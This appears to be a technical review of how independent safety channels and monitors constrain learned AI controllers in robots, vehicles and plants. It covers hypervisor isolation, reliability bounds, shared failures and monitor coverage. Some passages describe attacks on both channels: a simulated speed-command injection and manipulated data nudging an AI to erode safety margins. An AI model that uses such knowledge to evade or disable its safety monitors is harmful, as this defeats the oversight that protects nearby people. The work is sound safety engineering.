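| What keeps the channels apart | Wiring | Circuits on the chip | Software, with the processor's memory protection |
| Main drawback | Space, weight and cost | Physical faults can reach both | Isolation needs evidence for software and timing |

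A separate PLC is the easiest option to defend as independent, because an inspector can trace nearly every connection between it and the AI. Its drawback is the extra hardware, which matters on a drone but hardly at all on an arm bolted to a factory floor.

A safety processor on the AI's chip keeps running if the AI's software crashes, but it is less well protected against physical disturbances. When a large neural network starts a calculation, the chip's power consumption jumps, which can briefly lower the voltage and heat the silicon that both channels share. An external watchdog with its own power supply and clock can cut power to the motors if the whole chip stops responding, but it cannot detect a wrong distance calculation while the chip still responds.

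Isolated domains, which a hypervisor creates, need the least extra hardware. The type of hypervisor used here is a small program that runs directly on the hardware and divides it among several operating systems. It has to prevent the AI from writing into the safety channel's memory and from slowing that channel down. Programs on different cores still compete for caches and memory buses, so a busy neural network can delay a safety program without accessing its data.

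### Neural networks beside a safe controller

*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which a team at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa built and tested on two machines. The team treats every neural network as untrustworthy and runs it in a "rich" domain under Linux, a large operating system with many services. The safe domain contains the monitor and the backup controller, and only the safe domain commands the motors. A hypervisor called CLARE gives each domain its own cores, memory and ports, divides the cache between them, and reserves memory bandwidth for each.

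On the second machine, the safe and rich domains exchange data through two buffers. Each domain can write to its own buffer but only read the other's. The network can therefore send a wrong command but cannot overwrite the monitor's data.

| | Inverted pendulum | Wheeled rover |
|---|---|---|
| Rich domain | Linux, three cores | Ubuntu Linux, two cores |
| Safe domain | Small real-time operating system, one core | Reduced Ubuntu Linux, two cores |
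| The network's task | Keep a pole upright | Drive along a corridor |
| Backup | Conventional balancing controller | Speed limits and a stop |
| Control period | 4 ms | 100 ms |

A network with only 769 parameters balances the pendulum, a pole on the end of a rotating arm. The monitor calculates an instability index that is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control when it drops below 0.1. In the published test, a push unsettled the pole and the network drove it towards a fall, but the backup recovered it.

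In 10,000 measurements, the time between sending the pendulum's state and receiving the network's command ranged from 0.29 to 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest reply met the 4-millisecond deadline by only 0.02 milliseconds. These measurements do not establish the longest possible delay, but a late reply should not endanger the pendulum, because the monitor also checks that fresh commands keep arriving and can switch to the backup if they stop.

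The switching rule also has a gap because the monitor checks only the pendulum's current state and does not predict the effect of the next command. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a stability guarantee requires this prediction, but they left it out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious. They never saw the omission cause a problem in their experiments.

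The rover can drive at about 3 metres per second and finds obstacles with a LiDAR, a type of laser scanner. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the safe domain limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1.0, and finally stops it. The rover stays stopped until a person acknowledges the stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe domain triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond LiDAR cycle.

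In another test, the team simulated an attack through the rich domain's internet connection by doubling the network's speed commands to as much as 2 metres per second. The safe domain reduced them near the walls, and the rover completed the 20-metre course without a safety stop. This shows that the limiter can contain excessive commands. The test provides little evidence about the hypervisor, because the simulated attacker used an input that the team had built for the test and never tried to break into the safe domain.

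The rover's channels also have more in common than the pendulum's. Both domains run versions of Ubuntu and ROS2, a collection of robot software, so the same bug could be in both. The safe domain converts the LiDAR data into three distances and sends them to the network. An error in that conversion would give both the network and the monitor wrong input, even if the hypervisor worked perfectly.

The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that the design is practical than that its channels are independent. Both networks were small enough to run on ordinary processor cores, while a VLA normally needs an accelerator that moves far more data through memory. Nesti and colleagues left accelerators for future work. Three of the seven authors have a financial stake in Accelerat, the company behind CLARE, which is another reason for outsiders to try to break the isolation.

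### The beta factor for hardware failures

For random hardware failures, engineers can put a number on the remaining dependence. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a channel's dangerous failures that have a cause affecting both channels, such as heat or vibration. If each channel fails dangerously at the rate λ, and a test finds and repairs any failure every T hours, the rate at which a one-out-of-two arrangement loses its protection is approximately

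λ(both) ≈ βλ + (1 − β)²λ²T

The left-hand term on the right of the equation counts shared failures, and the other term counts separate failures that happen to fall within the same test interval. Suppose each channel fails dangerously at 10⁻⁶ per hour and β is 2%:

| Time between tests | Separate failures, per hour | Shared failures, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
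| 1 year | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

More frequent testing cannot bring the total failure rate below 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in about 5,700 years of operation. A lower β or more reliable channels would reduce this limit, but in this simple model a third channel of the same kind would not, because a shared cause disables all three. With daily tests, an engineer who assumed full independence would calculate a rate about 800 times too low.

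Designers usually estimate β from a checklist. Under ISO 13849, a design earns points for measures such as keeping cables apart and protecting against overvoltage, and the guillotine earned 20 points for its two types of chip. A design needs 65 of 100 points, and the standard's simplified calculation then assumes a β of 2%. That may be too low for some industries. Norwegian researchers who reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas facilities obtained higher values of β than many data sources give. With a β of 10%, the floor in the example would rise to 10⁻⁷ per hour, just outside the range for PL e.

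The beta factor does not cover design faults, because they do not arise as a fraction of hardware failures. Suppose both channels contain the same programming error, and a situation that triggers it occurs once every thousand hours. Both channels then fail together at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour, 50,000 times the floor in the example, even if no component breaks. Better components and more frequent hardware tests would not change that rate.

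*Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) cites an earlier review of 97 events involving digital systems from 2005 to 2015, of which 18 were potential or confirmed common-cause failures. Its own review of US safety reports from 2016 to 2023 found that 20 of 43 digital events were related to software. These counts cannot be used to estimate a beta factor, because operators reported only significant events and the databases lack consistent operating hours. But they suggest that a calculation limited to random hardware failures would miss a large part of the risk.

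### The A340 that ignored its low-fuel signal

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London was in Dutch airspace when one of its four engines lost power. A few minutes later, a second engine began to fail. The tanks feeding those engines were empty, although more than 25 tonnes of fuel remained in other tanks. The crew opened valves that let the engines draw from those other tanks, the second engine recovered, and the aircraft landed in Amsterdam with all 311 people unhurt.

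The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007) traces the emergency to the two computers that moved fuel between the tanks. Each rated its own health on an eight-step scale, and the one with the healthier rating became the master, which alone could command the pumps and valves. During the flight, the master's outputs failed, including the data lines that carried its warnings. It still remained master, possibly because the other computer had rated its own health even lower. The fuel transfer stopped, and the crew received no timely warning.

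The aircraft also had units called fuel data concentrators, which generated a separate low-level signal when between 704 and 840 kilograms of fuel remained in either of the tanks that ran dry. But the computer that displayed warnings used this signal only if it classified both main fuel computers as faulty. It classified one of them as working, so it did not use the signal.

Another safeguard was a processor in each fuel computer that checked the computer's fuel calculations with different algorithms. It was supposed to cut off the computer's outputs if a low-fuel warning was missing, but a programming mistake in the installed version had removed that ability.

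Littlewood and Rushby describe the problem as a common-cause fault in the requirements. The same mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health left the wrong computer in charge and made the system ignore the independent signal. They suggest that the designers ignored this signal to avoid false alarms, since the main computers had more sensor data and could judge the fuel level more accurately. Investigators recommended that the independent signal always be able to trigger the warning.

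A robot would have the same flaw if its controller ignored the safety scanner whenever the AI reported that it was working normally. That report may be wrong in exactly the situations when the robot needs the scanner. A safety channel therefore needs authority to act on its own measurements, regardless of any assessment of the AI's health.

### Attacks on both channels

An attacker can also be a common cause of failure in both channels, and a low hardware failure rate does not protect against this. Random failures rarely affect two channels in the same hour, but an attacker can choose the moment and may reach both through one stolen password or maintenance laptop. In 2017, attackers penetrated an industrial plant's safety controllers with malware designed to manipulate them.

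The update path matters particularly for physical AI because it is convenient to send new models and new safety software to a fleet through the same server. NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms* (2009), guidance from the US nuclear regulator, calls for much stricter separation. A physical disconnection or hardwired interlock, not just a software lock, has to prevent engineers from changing safety software while its channel is in operation. A workstation should be able to alter only one safety division at a time, so that a mistake or an intruder cannot change them all together. NRC incorporated this guidance into a regulatory guide in July 2023.

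An attacker may also deceive the AI without touching the safety software. Koelemij (2026), a process-automation specialist, warns in the opinion piece *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that manipulated data could lead an AI to make many small changes, each plausible on its own, that gradually use up a plant's safety margin. Koelemij therefore argues that an AI must never be able to change trip settings, suppress safety functions or bypass safeguards.

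This protects the safety channel's settings but not its sensor data. On the Sant'Anna rover, a false LiDAR signal would give both the network and the monitor wrong data, without the attacker having to break into the computer. A second sensor that works on a different principle would make such an attack harder.

### Reading the AI's plan, world model or confidence

A safety channel could use information from the AI as well as from its own sensors. This information includes the AI's plan, its world model (its estimate of what is where and what will happen next) and often a measure of its confidence. Engineers disagree about whether a safety channel that uses this information is still independent.

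The safety channel has good reasons to use information from the AI channel. A safety filter has to read the AI's proposed action to check it. A longer plan can reveal a collision before the machine starts moving towards it, and the AI's cameras may see a person whom a pallet hides from the safety scanner. Nesti and colleagues note that a monitor could also examine a network's internal activity for signs of unreliable output, though they did not test this. The KTH supervisor from the first section reads the planned path and data on nearby objects.

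The argument against letting the safety channel use the AI's information is that this information is least reliable when the safety channel is most needed. If the AI has overlooked a person, its world model will show clear floor where the person is, and the AI will plan a path through them and may report high confidence. Suppose a person stands 1 metre from the UR10e arm in the earlier speed table, but the AI's world model puts the distance at 2 metres. A safety channel that used the AI's distance would let the arm move at 1.41 metres per second instead of 0.56.

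The safety channel's independence depends largely on whether it checks the information it receives from the AI or simply trusts it. It can check a plan against its own measurements without trusting the AI. It also has to confirm that the machine follows the plan, because the AI may change the plan after the check. If the safety channel checks every 50 milliseconds, an arm moving at 1 metre per second can travel 5 centimetres off the plan before the next check, so the safety margin has to include that distance plus the stopping distance.

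As with the certified set in the previous section, information from the AI about the surroundings is safer to use if it can only make the limits stricter. For a speed limit, the rule is

v(limit) = min( v(own), v(AI) )

Here v(own) is the limit calculated from the safety channel's own sensors, and v(AI) is the limit calculated from the AI's data. In the example, the scanner's limit of 0.56 metres per second applies whatever the world model contains. If the AI detects a hidden person and calls for 0.3 metres per second, the arm slows to that speed. The AI's mistakes can therefore slow the arm unnecessarily but cannot raise the limit.

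Under the NRC guidance, a safety channel should likewise not depend on outside information to do its job, and such information must not be able to inhibit or delay the safety function. The channel may receive outside information only if it supports or improves the safety function, because every additional input makes the software more complex. A separate communications processor should receive the messages and place them in fixed memory locations. The safety processor accepts no outside interrupts and must finish its work on time even if it cannot read that memory. In a robot with this design, a flood of messages from the AI would not delay a stop.

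The stricter-limits rule works only where one action is clearly safer than another. Slowing a fixed arm usually makes it safer, but a humanoid about to fall may need to step quickly, and a car that swerves around an obstacle the AI detected by mistake may hit a real one. The channels can also lose their independence over time. If the AI's cameras find hidden people reliably for a year, a manufacturer may be tempted to remove a scanner and rely on the cameras, which would make the safety channel depend on the AI.

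Engineers can test whether the safety channel depends on the AI by fault injection, which IFA describes for machine controls. They introduce faults and check that the safety function still works. For physical AI, they would drop or delay the AI's messages, or replace them with misleading ones, including plausible plans and false reports of high confidence. If any of these faults could prevent the safety channel from acting in time, the safety case should cover the AI.

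## How reliable the two channels are together

Even if the AI cannot disable the safety channel, both can fail in the same situation. Engineers rate a protection system by its probability of failure on demand (pfd), where a demand is any occasion when the system has to act. The probability that both channels fail equals the product of their individual failure probabilities only if they fail independently. For example, if the AI mishandles one dangerous situation in a thousand and the safety channel also fails in one in a thousand, independent failures would lead to an accident in one dangerous situation in a million.

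### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known test of this assumption for software dates from the 1980s. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson describe how 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

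Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

The published counts also depend greatly on which programs are paired. In the table, program 8 comes from the University of Virginia and the other three from the University of California, Irvine. The expected figures come from multiplying the programs' failure rates.

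| Pair | Failures of each program | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 8 and 22 | 323 and 9,656 | 3.1 | 36 |
| 8 and 24 | 323 and 260 | 0.1 | 0 |

Program 20 failed in every case where program 8 did, so it would have been worthless as a backup for program 8, while program 24 would have been ideal. An engineer could not have predicted this from information about the programmers or their universities.

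About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, three radar echoes lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson blamed such faults on gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than on the specification. They cautioned that their result came from a single application and might not extend to other programs.

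AI coding tools make similar mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 48 programs that AI agents wrote in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many agents calculated the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. A company that has different AI models write the conventional software for its two channels should therefore not assume that the programs will fail independently.

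Diversity still helped on average. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the mean number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million, and 68% of the combinations never failed. But one bad program had caused more than half of all the individual failures, and voting is good at eliminating an outlier like that. The combinations that failed did so about 416 times on average, roughly as often as a typical faulty program alone, because voting cannot correct a mistake that the majority shares.

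### Difficult situations

Independent teams produce dependent failures because some situations are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Rushby give the formula that follows from this idea:

P(both fail) = pfd(A) × pfd(B) + Cov(θ(A), θ(B))

θ(A) is the probability that a program developed the way channel A was would fail on a given demand, and θ(B) is the same probability for channel B. Their covariance, Cov, is positive if demands that are difficult for one channel tend to be difficult for the other.

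Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and each channel fails in a tenth of these and never in the rest. Each channel then has a pfd of 10⁻³. Both channels fail in 1/10 × 1/10 of the hard situations, which is 10⁻⁴ of all situations. This is a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ obtained by multiplying the two pfds. The covariance accounts for 99% of the probability that both fail, even though the channels fail independently within the hard situations.

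The covariance can also be negative. Low sun blinds a camera but may hardly affect a radar, while a radar may have difficulty detecting objects that a camera detects easily. If each sensor's hard situations are easy for the other, the probability that both fail can be lower than the product of their individual failure probabilities. That is a good reason to use different sensors, but the engineer cannot determine the covariance from the design. Measuring it requires counting joint failures, which takes as much testing as measuring the reliability of the whole pair.

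### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance when one channel is very simple. In the early 1990s, Littlewood had helped assess Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults, so the requirement was a pfd of 10⁻³ or better. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so its design could conceivably contain no dangerous faults.

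A channel is "perfect" in this sense if no design fault will ever make it fail to protect the reactor, however long it operates. (Random hardware failures need a separate calculation, such as the one with the beta factor in the previous section.) Let p(A) be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p(B) the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. The argument has four steps:

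1. If A works or B is perfect, the reactor shuts down. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A fails. The system's probability of failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect from the day its designers finish it, and this does not change from one demand to the next. For given values of p(A) and p(B), it therefore provides no information about whether A will fail on today's demand.
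4. The two probabilities can be multiplied, which gives

P(system fails) ≤ p(A) × p(B)

In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) explain the third step with two urns. One contains all the demands that might occur, and the other contains all the programs that B's developers might have written. The draw from one urn does not affect the draw from the other.

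The result does not require the channels to fail independently. Step 2 already assumes the strongest possible dependence, so hard situations cannot make the bound worse. This assumption also means that an imperfect B does not improve the bound, even if it would have worked in most emergencies.

The weak point of the calculation is the estimate of p(B). An assessor can estimate p(A) by counting failures, but there is only one channel B, and it is either perfect or not, so p(B) expresses a degree of belief based on formal proofs, inspection and failure-free tests. A single failure in the final tests shows that the channel is not perfect, and the developers then have to replace it. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but they acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities.

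### Doubt about shared causes

An assessor does not know p(A) and p(B) exactly, and new evidence about one can change opinions about the other. If channel A fails in a test because its developers misunderstood the reactor, the assessor will also have less confidence in channel B. To account for this, the assessor sets aside a probability C that both channels share a fault, and assumes that the system will certainly fail if they do:

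P(system fails) ≤ C + P(A) × P(B)

P(A) and P(B) are now the assessor's best estimates. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P(A) and 10⁻² for P(B), for a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵. If better engineering reduced P(A) and P(B) to 10⁻⁴ each, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵. British nuclear guidance recommends never claiming less than 10⁻⁵ for common causes, so two channels alone could not support a much stronger claim than this.

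### Monitors on machines that run continuously

A reactor protection system waits for rare demands, while a robot's AI acts all the time and may do something dangerous at any moment. Littlewood and Rushby therefore derive a version for a working channel with a monitor, expressed as an hourly rate. For missed interventions, the bound is

rate ≤ M1 + F(A) × P(B1)

F(A) is the rate at which the AI violates the safety requirement. P(B1) is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss such a violation. M1 is the rate of missed interventions caused by anything the two channels share, such as a dirty sensor. The A340 fuel emergency was this kind of failure, because one wrong assessment of a computer's health affected both the control and the warning.

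| M1, per hour | F(A), per hour | P(B1) | Bound, per hour | Equivalent to one in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 57 years |

In the first row, the AI takes a dangerous action once every six weeks, and the monitor fails to intervene once in ten years. Making the monitor ten times less likely to be faulty adds only one year to that interval, as does making the AI ten times safer. Reducing the shared part by the same factor adds 47 years. With numbers like these, a manufacturer should next spend money on a separate sensor rather than on further proofs about the monitor.

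The formula for needless interventions has the same structure:

rate ≤ M2 + F(B2) × P(B2)

P(B2) is the probability that the monitor has a fault capable of causing needless interventions, F(B2) is how often it intervenes needlessly if it has one, and M2 again covers shared causes. If a faulty monitor would stop the machine needlessly once in a thousand hours, and the probability of such a fault is 10⁻³, the product is 10⁻⁶ per hour. The AI's failure rate does not appear because only the monitor can intervene. P(B1) and P(B2) have to be separate because a monitor that kept the machine stopped permanently would never miss an intervention but would be useless.

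Aviation guidelines already allow a function that needs the highest assurance level, A, to consist of a working channel built to level C and a monitor built to level A. This arrangement resembles an AI with a verified monitor, although even level C requires far more documented development than a learned model can provide.

A perfect monitor is also limited by the property it checks. In 1997, the crew of an American Airlines Airbus A300 was trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor triggered a reset that blanked the cockpit displays. As its designers had specified, the monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of corrupted data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the match between the monitored property and the real danger varies from one situation to another, so engineers have to treat it as a matter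 of reliability rather than perfection.

This limits the formula's use for robots. The rule "stop if the scanner reports anything within 1.2 metres" is simple enough that its program may well be perfect, but whether the scanner reports every person depends on clothing, posture and dirt. If the AI's cameras have trouble with the same people, the covariance between the two channels' failures must be taken into account again. The bound F(A) × P(B1) is therefore convincing for the monitor's logic but much less so for its perception.

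### Mobileye's Primary, Guardian and Fallback

Some automotive suppliers rely on independence between complex channels. Mobileye, for example, uses three systems in its self-driving software. The Primary proposes a path, the Guardian checks whether that path is valid, and the Fallback keeps its own path ready. The car follows the Primary's path if the Guardian approves it and the Fallback's path otherwise.

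The scheme extends majority voting to questions with more than two answers. If a camera, a radar and a lidar each give a yes-or-no answer on whether to brake, at least two always agree. On where the lane runs, they may give three different answers, with no majority. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a presentation by Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, states a theorem about the scheme. If each system fails with a probability of at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combined system fails with a probability of the order of ε².

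The theorem is easy to check, because the combination can go wrong in only three ways:

- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian approves its path.
- The Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects its path, and the Fallback is wrong too.
- The Primary is right, but the Guardian rejects its path and the Fallback is wrong.

Each of the three cases requires two failures, so if the failures are independent, each case has a probability of at most ε². With ε = 10⁻⁴, that is at most 10⁻⁸ per case and at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ in total.

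Now suppose that the Guardian misses a tenth of the Primary's failures, for instance because worn lane markings confuse both. The car then follows a wrong path with a probability of 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, a thousand times the 10⁻⁸ expected if their failures were independent. The Guardian's overall error rate could still be 10⁻⁴, since these misses occur in only one situation in 100,000. Tests of each system on its own would therefore give the same results in both cases, and the difference would show up only in a record of what the Guardian did when the Primary was wrong.

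Using different sensors makes independence more plausible, but the theorem assumes independence without providing evidence for it. Littlewood and Rushby's argument cannot replace the assumption, because a Guardian that judges whether a path fits the road is far too complex to be claimed perfect. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) bases its safety case partly on a failure rate, but also requires the system to eliminate "unreasonable risk" and the manufacturer to disclose where it draws the line.

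### Almost perfect channels

Researchers in London have since tried to make the claim of perfection easier to support. One result lets assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p(A) is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that p(B) is below 10⁻⁴, can be 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. This holds no matter how the two opinions depend on each other. But 15% doubt is large for a safety system, and the result does not limit how high the pfd could be if the doubt is justified.

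Tests provide surprisingly little support for perfection. Zhao and colleagues had found that, under the most cautious assumptions, even an infinite number of successful tests need not increase confidence that a channel is perfect. The channel may simply have a fault so rare that no test has triggered it. They therefore replaced perfection with "quasi-perfection", meaning a pfd no greater than some very small number ε. If p(B) is now the probability that channel B falls short of this, the bound becomes

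P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − p(B)) + p(A) × p(B)

The added term is ε rather than ε × p(A), because the few failures of a quasi-perfect channel might all happen when A also fails.

For a reactor with two demands a year over 50 years, a pfd of 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance that the channel will never fail in service. If people enter the scanner's field in a robot cell 20 times an hour, 4,000 hours a year for ten years, the channel has to respond 800,000 times. The same 99% chance then requires a pfd of about 10⁻⁸, or about 10⁻¹¹ across a fleet of a thousand cells. At such low probabilities, quasi-perfection is hard to distinguish from perfection, so it is a less useful relaxation for a robot than for a reactor.

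Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, found that these assumptions are cautious as long as nothing fails but can become far too optimistic once a channel does. If channel A fails in a test and B saves the system, the calculation implies that the system is perfect. This is because step 2 of the original argument assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so a single rescue would prove that B is perfect, which is absurd. Popov recommends recording the failures of each channel separately instead of counting only failures of the whole system.

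### A safer driver in a less safe car

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) shows why robot makers can't always calculate a machine's crash rate from its monitor's coverage, the share of the AI's dangerous actions that the monitor catches. Makers could try this calculation to avoid needing a perfect monitor. If the AI would cause one crash in 1,000 hours and the monitor prevents 99% of those crashes, the predicted rate is one crash in 100,000 hours. After an update, the maker would only have to measure the new AI's crash rate and multiply again.

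The researchers trained a neural network to drive in a simulated city and saved it at five stages of training. A separate monitor used a simulated lidar and conventional software to detect obstacles and brake. Each version of the network drove through 2,400 scenarios with different routes and amounts of traffic. They first recorded each drive without the monitor, then replayed it and let the monitor brake in the last two seconds before a crash. The table compares two versions, with results averaged over four levels of traffic.

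| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.154 | 0.174 |
| Crashes per km predicted from the second version's coverage | – | 0.107 |

The fifth version of the network drove better on its own than an earlier version, but crashed more often when each was paired with the monitor. Further training had eliminated many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented. A larger share of the remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent, and its coverage in normal traffic fell from 76% to 57%. Combining the network's new crash rate with the monitor's old coverage would have underestimated the true crash rate of the two together by 39%.

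Even the best of these simulated cars crashed every few kilometres, so the numbers do not apply to real vehicles. Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. They also did not let the monitor cause accidents by braking needlessly. The monitor still made every version of the network safer.

Coverage describes the monitor paired with a particular AI, so any retraining of the AI can change it. Retraining doesn't affect the bound with P(B1) in this way, because the bound leaves out the crashes that an imperfect monitor catches. But a monitor that misses a quarter of all crashes is certainly imperfect, so P(B1) is 1 and the bound guarantees no improvement over the AI alone. Developers of such monitors therefore have to retest the monitor and the AI together after each update.

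### How much testing the claims need

If a system passes about 3/p random tests without a failure, this supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that its probability of failure per demand is below p. This is because a system that fails with probability p on each demand has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n tests, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. The same rule applies to hours of operation.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Evidence needed, without a failure |
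|---|---|
| Pfd below 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 demands |
| AI acts dangerously less than once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours |
| AI and monitor together fail less often than 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | 270,000 hours, or 31 years |
| AI and monitor together fail less often than 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours, or 34,000 years |
| Monitor misses less than 1% of the AI's dangerous actions | 300 dangerous actions |

Splitting the claim greatly reduces the testing needed. A hundred robots can accumulate the 3,000 hours for the AI in little more than a day, so the test can be repeated after each update, and the monitor's developers can support P(B1) with proofs. But no short test supports the value of M1. To show by operation alone that shared causes lead to less than one missed intervention in 100,000 hours, the system must run for 300,000 hours without such a miss. M1, the dominant term in the worked example,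 is therefore the term that depends most on engineering judgement.

Measuring coverage is no easier, because if the AI acts dangerously once in a thousand hours, collecting 300 dangerous actions takes 300,000 hours. Simulation can produce them much faster, and it lets testers compare the same drive with and without the monitor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, recommends such tests of the whole system. It cites a study in which simulated drives revealed safety violations that tests of the learned component alone had missed. The survey describes three measures: the safety the monitor adds, the hazard that remains, and the availability lost to needless interventions.

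The test cases also have to occur as often as they would in real operation, and the tester must be able to tell right responses from wrong ones reliably. Littlewood and Rushby consider such testing feasible down to a pfd of about 10⁻⁴. A search for the worst cases does not meet the first condition. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes a method that searches simulated traffic for situations in which a learned monitor makes wrong predictions, then retrains the monitor on them. This is a good way to find and repair weaknesses, but it does not yield a failure rate, because the search deliberately picks situations that are rare on the road and each retraining produces a new monitor that has no test record yet.

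## What the safety channel can perceive and specify

A safety channel acts on its own estimate of the world, so it cannot prevent a collision with something it does not detect. A proof that its program brakes for every obstacle on its list does not cover obstacles missing from the list. For example, the scanner in the bracket-sorting cell sweeps a single plane at shin height, so it detects a standing person's legs but would miss someone climbing across a workbench above that plane. Even a channel that detected everything could enforce only the limits that engineers have written down.

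### A person or a pallet

Designers can choose between two kinds of sensing, each with a serious weakness. A range sensor, such as a laser scanner or lidar, measures where surfaces are. Engineers can calculate from its geometry what it will detect, but it cannot tell a person from a pallet. A neural network can usually tell them apart in a camera image, but nobody can prove that it always will. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) notes that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so known methods can take impractically long on large ones.

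By the earlier speed table, the UR10e arm may approach a person 1 metre away at no more than 0.56 metres per second. A channel that relies on the range sensor cannot recognise pallets, so it has to apply the same limit to them, which reduces output. The network can recognise pallets, but if it mistakes a crouching person for one, the arm may approach that person at full speed.

Bansal and colleagues argue that a vehicle can avoid collisions without recognizing what the obstacles are. It has to reach its destination while staying out of the areas that obstacles occupy. Staying out of each area separately is the same as staying out of all of them combined, so it does not matter which obstacle is which. They also examined four fatal crashes of cars under automated control that have public investigation reports. In three, the car had failed to detect a truck, a white semi-trailer or a crash barrier.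 In the fourth, the perception system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ultimately ignored the person. A system that only checked whether something was in the way could not have made that mistake.

The argument is convincing for braking in front of a stationary object. Recognising an object becomes useful when the channel has to predict movement, because a pedestrian at the kerb, unlike a bollard, may step into the road. It also matters when a collision is unavoidable and the car has to choose what to hit.

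### Wan and colleagues' limit theorem

Wan and colleagues, whose separation theorem appeared in the section on safety filters, prove a second theorem about situations that look alike. Suppose an action is safe in situation x but dangerous in situation x′, and the filter has to tell from its sensor readings which of the two it is in. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

- α is the risk of admitting a bad action: the probability that, in x′, the filter's certified set contains a dangerous action.
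- β is the loss of usefulness: the probability that, in x, the filter withholds the safe action.
- δ measures how well the readings distinguish x from x′. It is 0 if both situations produce the same readings equally often, and 1 if no reading could come from both. (Mathematicians call it the total variation distance.)

In x′, the filter admits the action with probability at most α. The probability of any outcome that depends on the readings differs by at most δ between x′ and x, so in x the filter admits the action with probability at most α + δ. That probability is also at least 1 − β, which proves the inequality.

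Suppose a depth sensor above a robot cell measures the height of whatever is beside the arm. A parts bin is 0.9 metres tall and a crouching person is 1.0 metres tall. The arm may move at full speed beside the bin but not beside the person. Single readings scatter around the true height with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and averaging several independent readings reduces the scatter. The designers accept an α of 1%.

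| Readings averaged | δ | Theorem's limit on how often the filter can allow full speed beside the bin | Best that a height threshold achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 39% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.68 | 69% | 37% |
| 25 | 0.99 | 99.8% | 99.6% |

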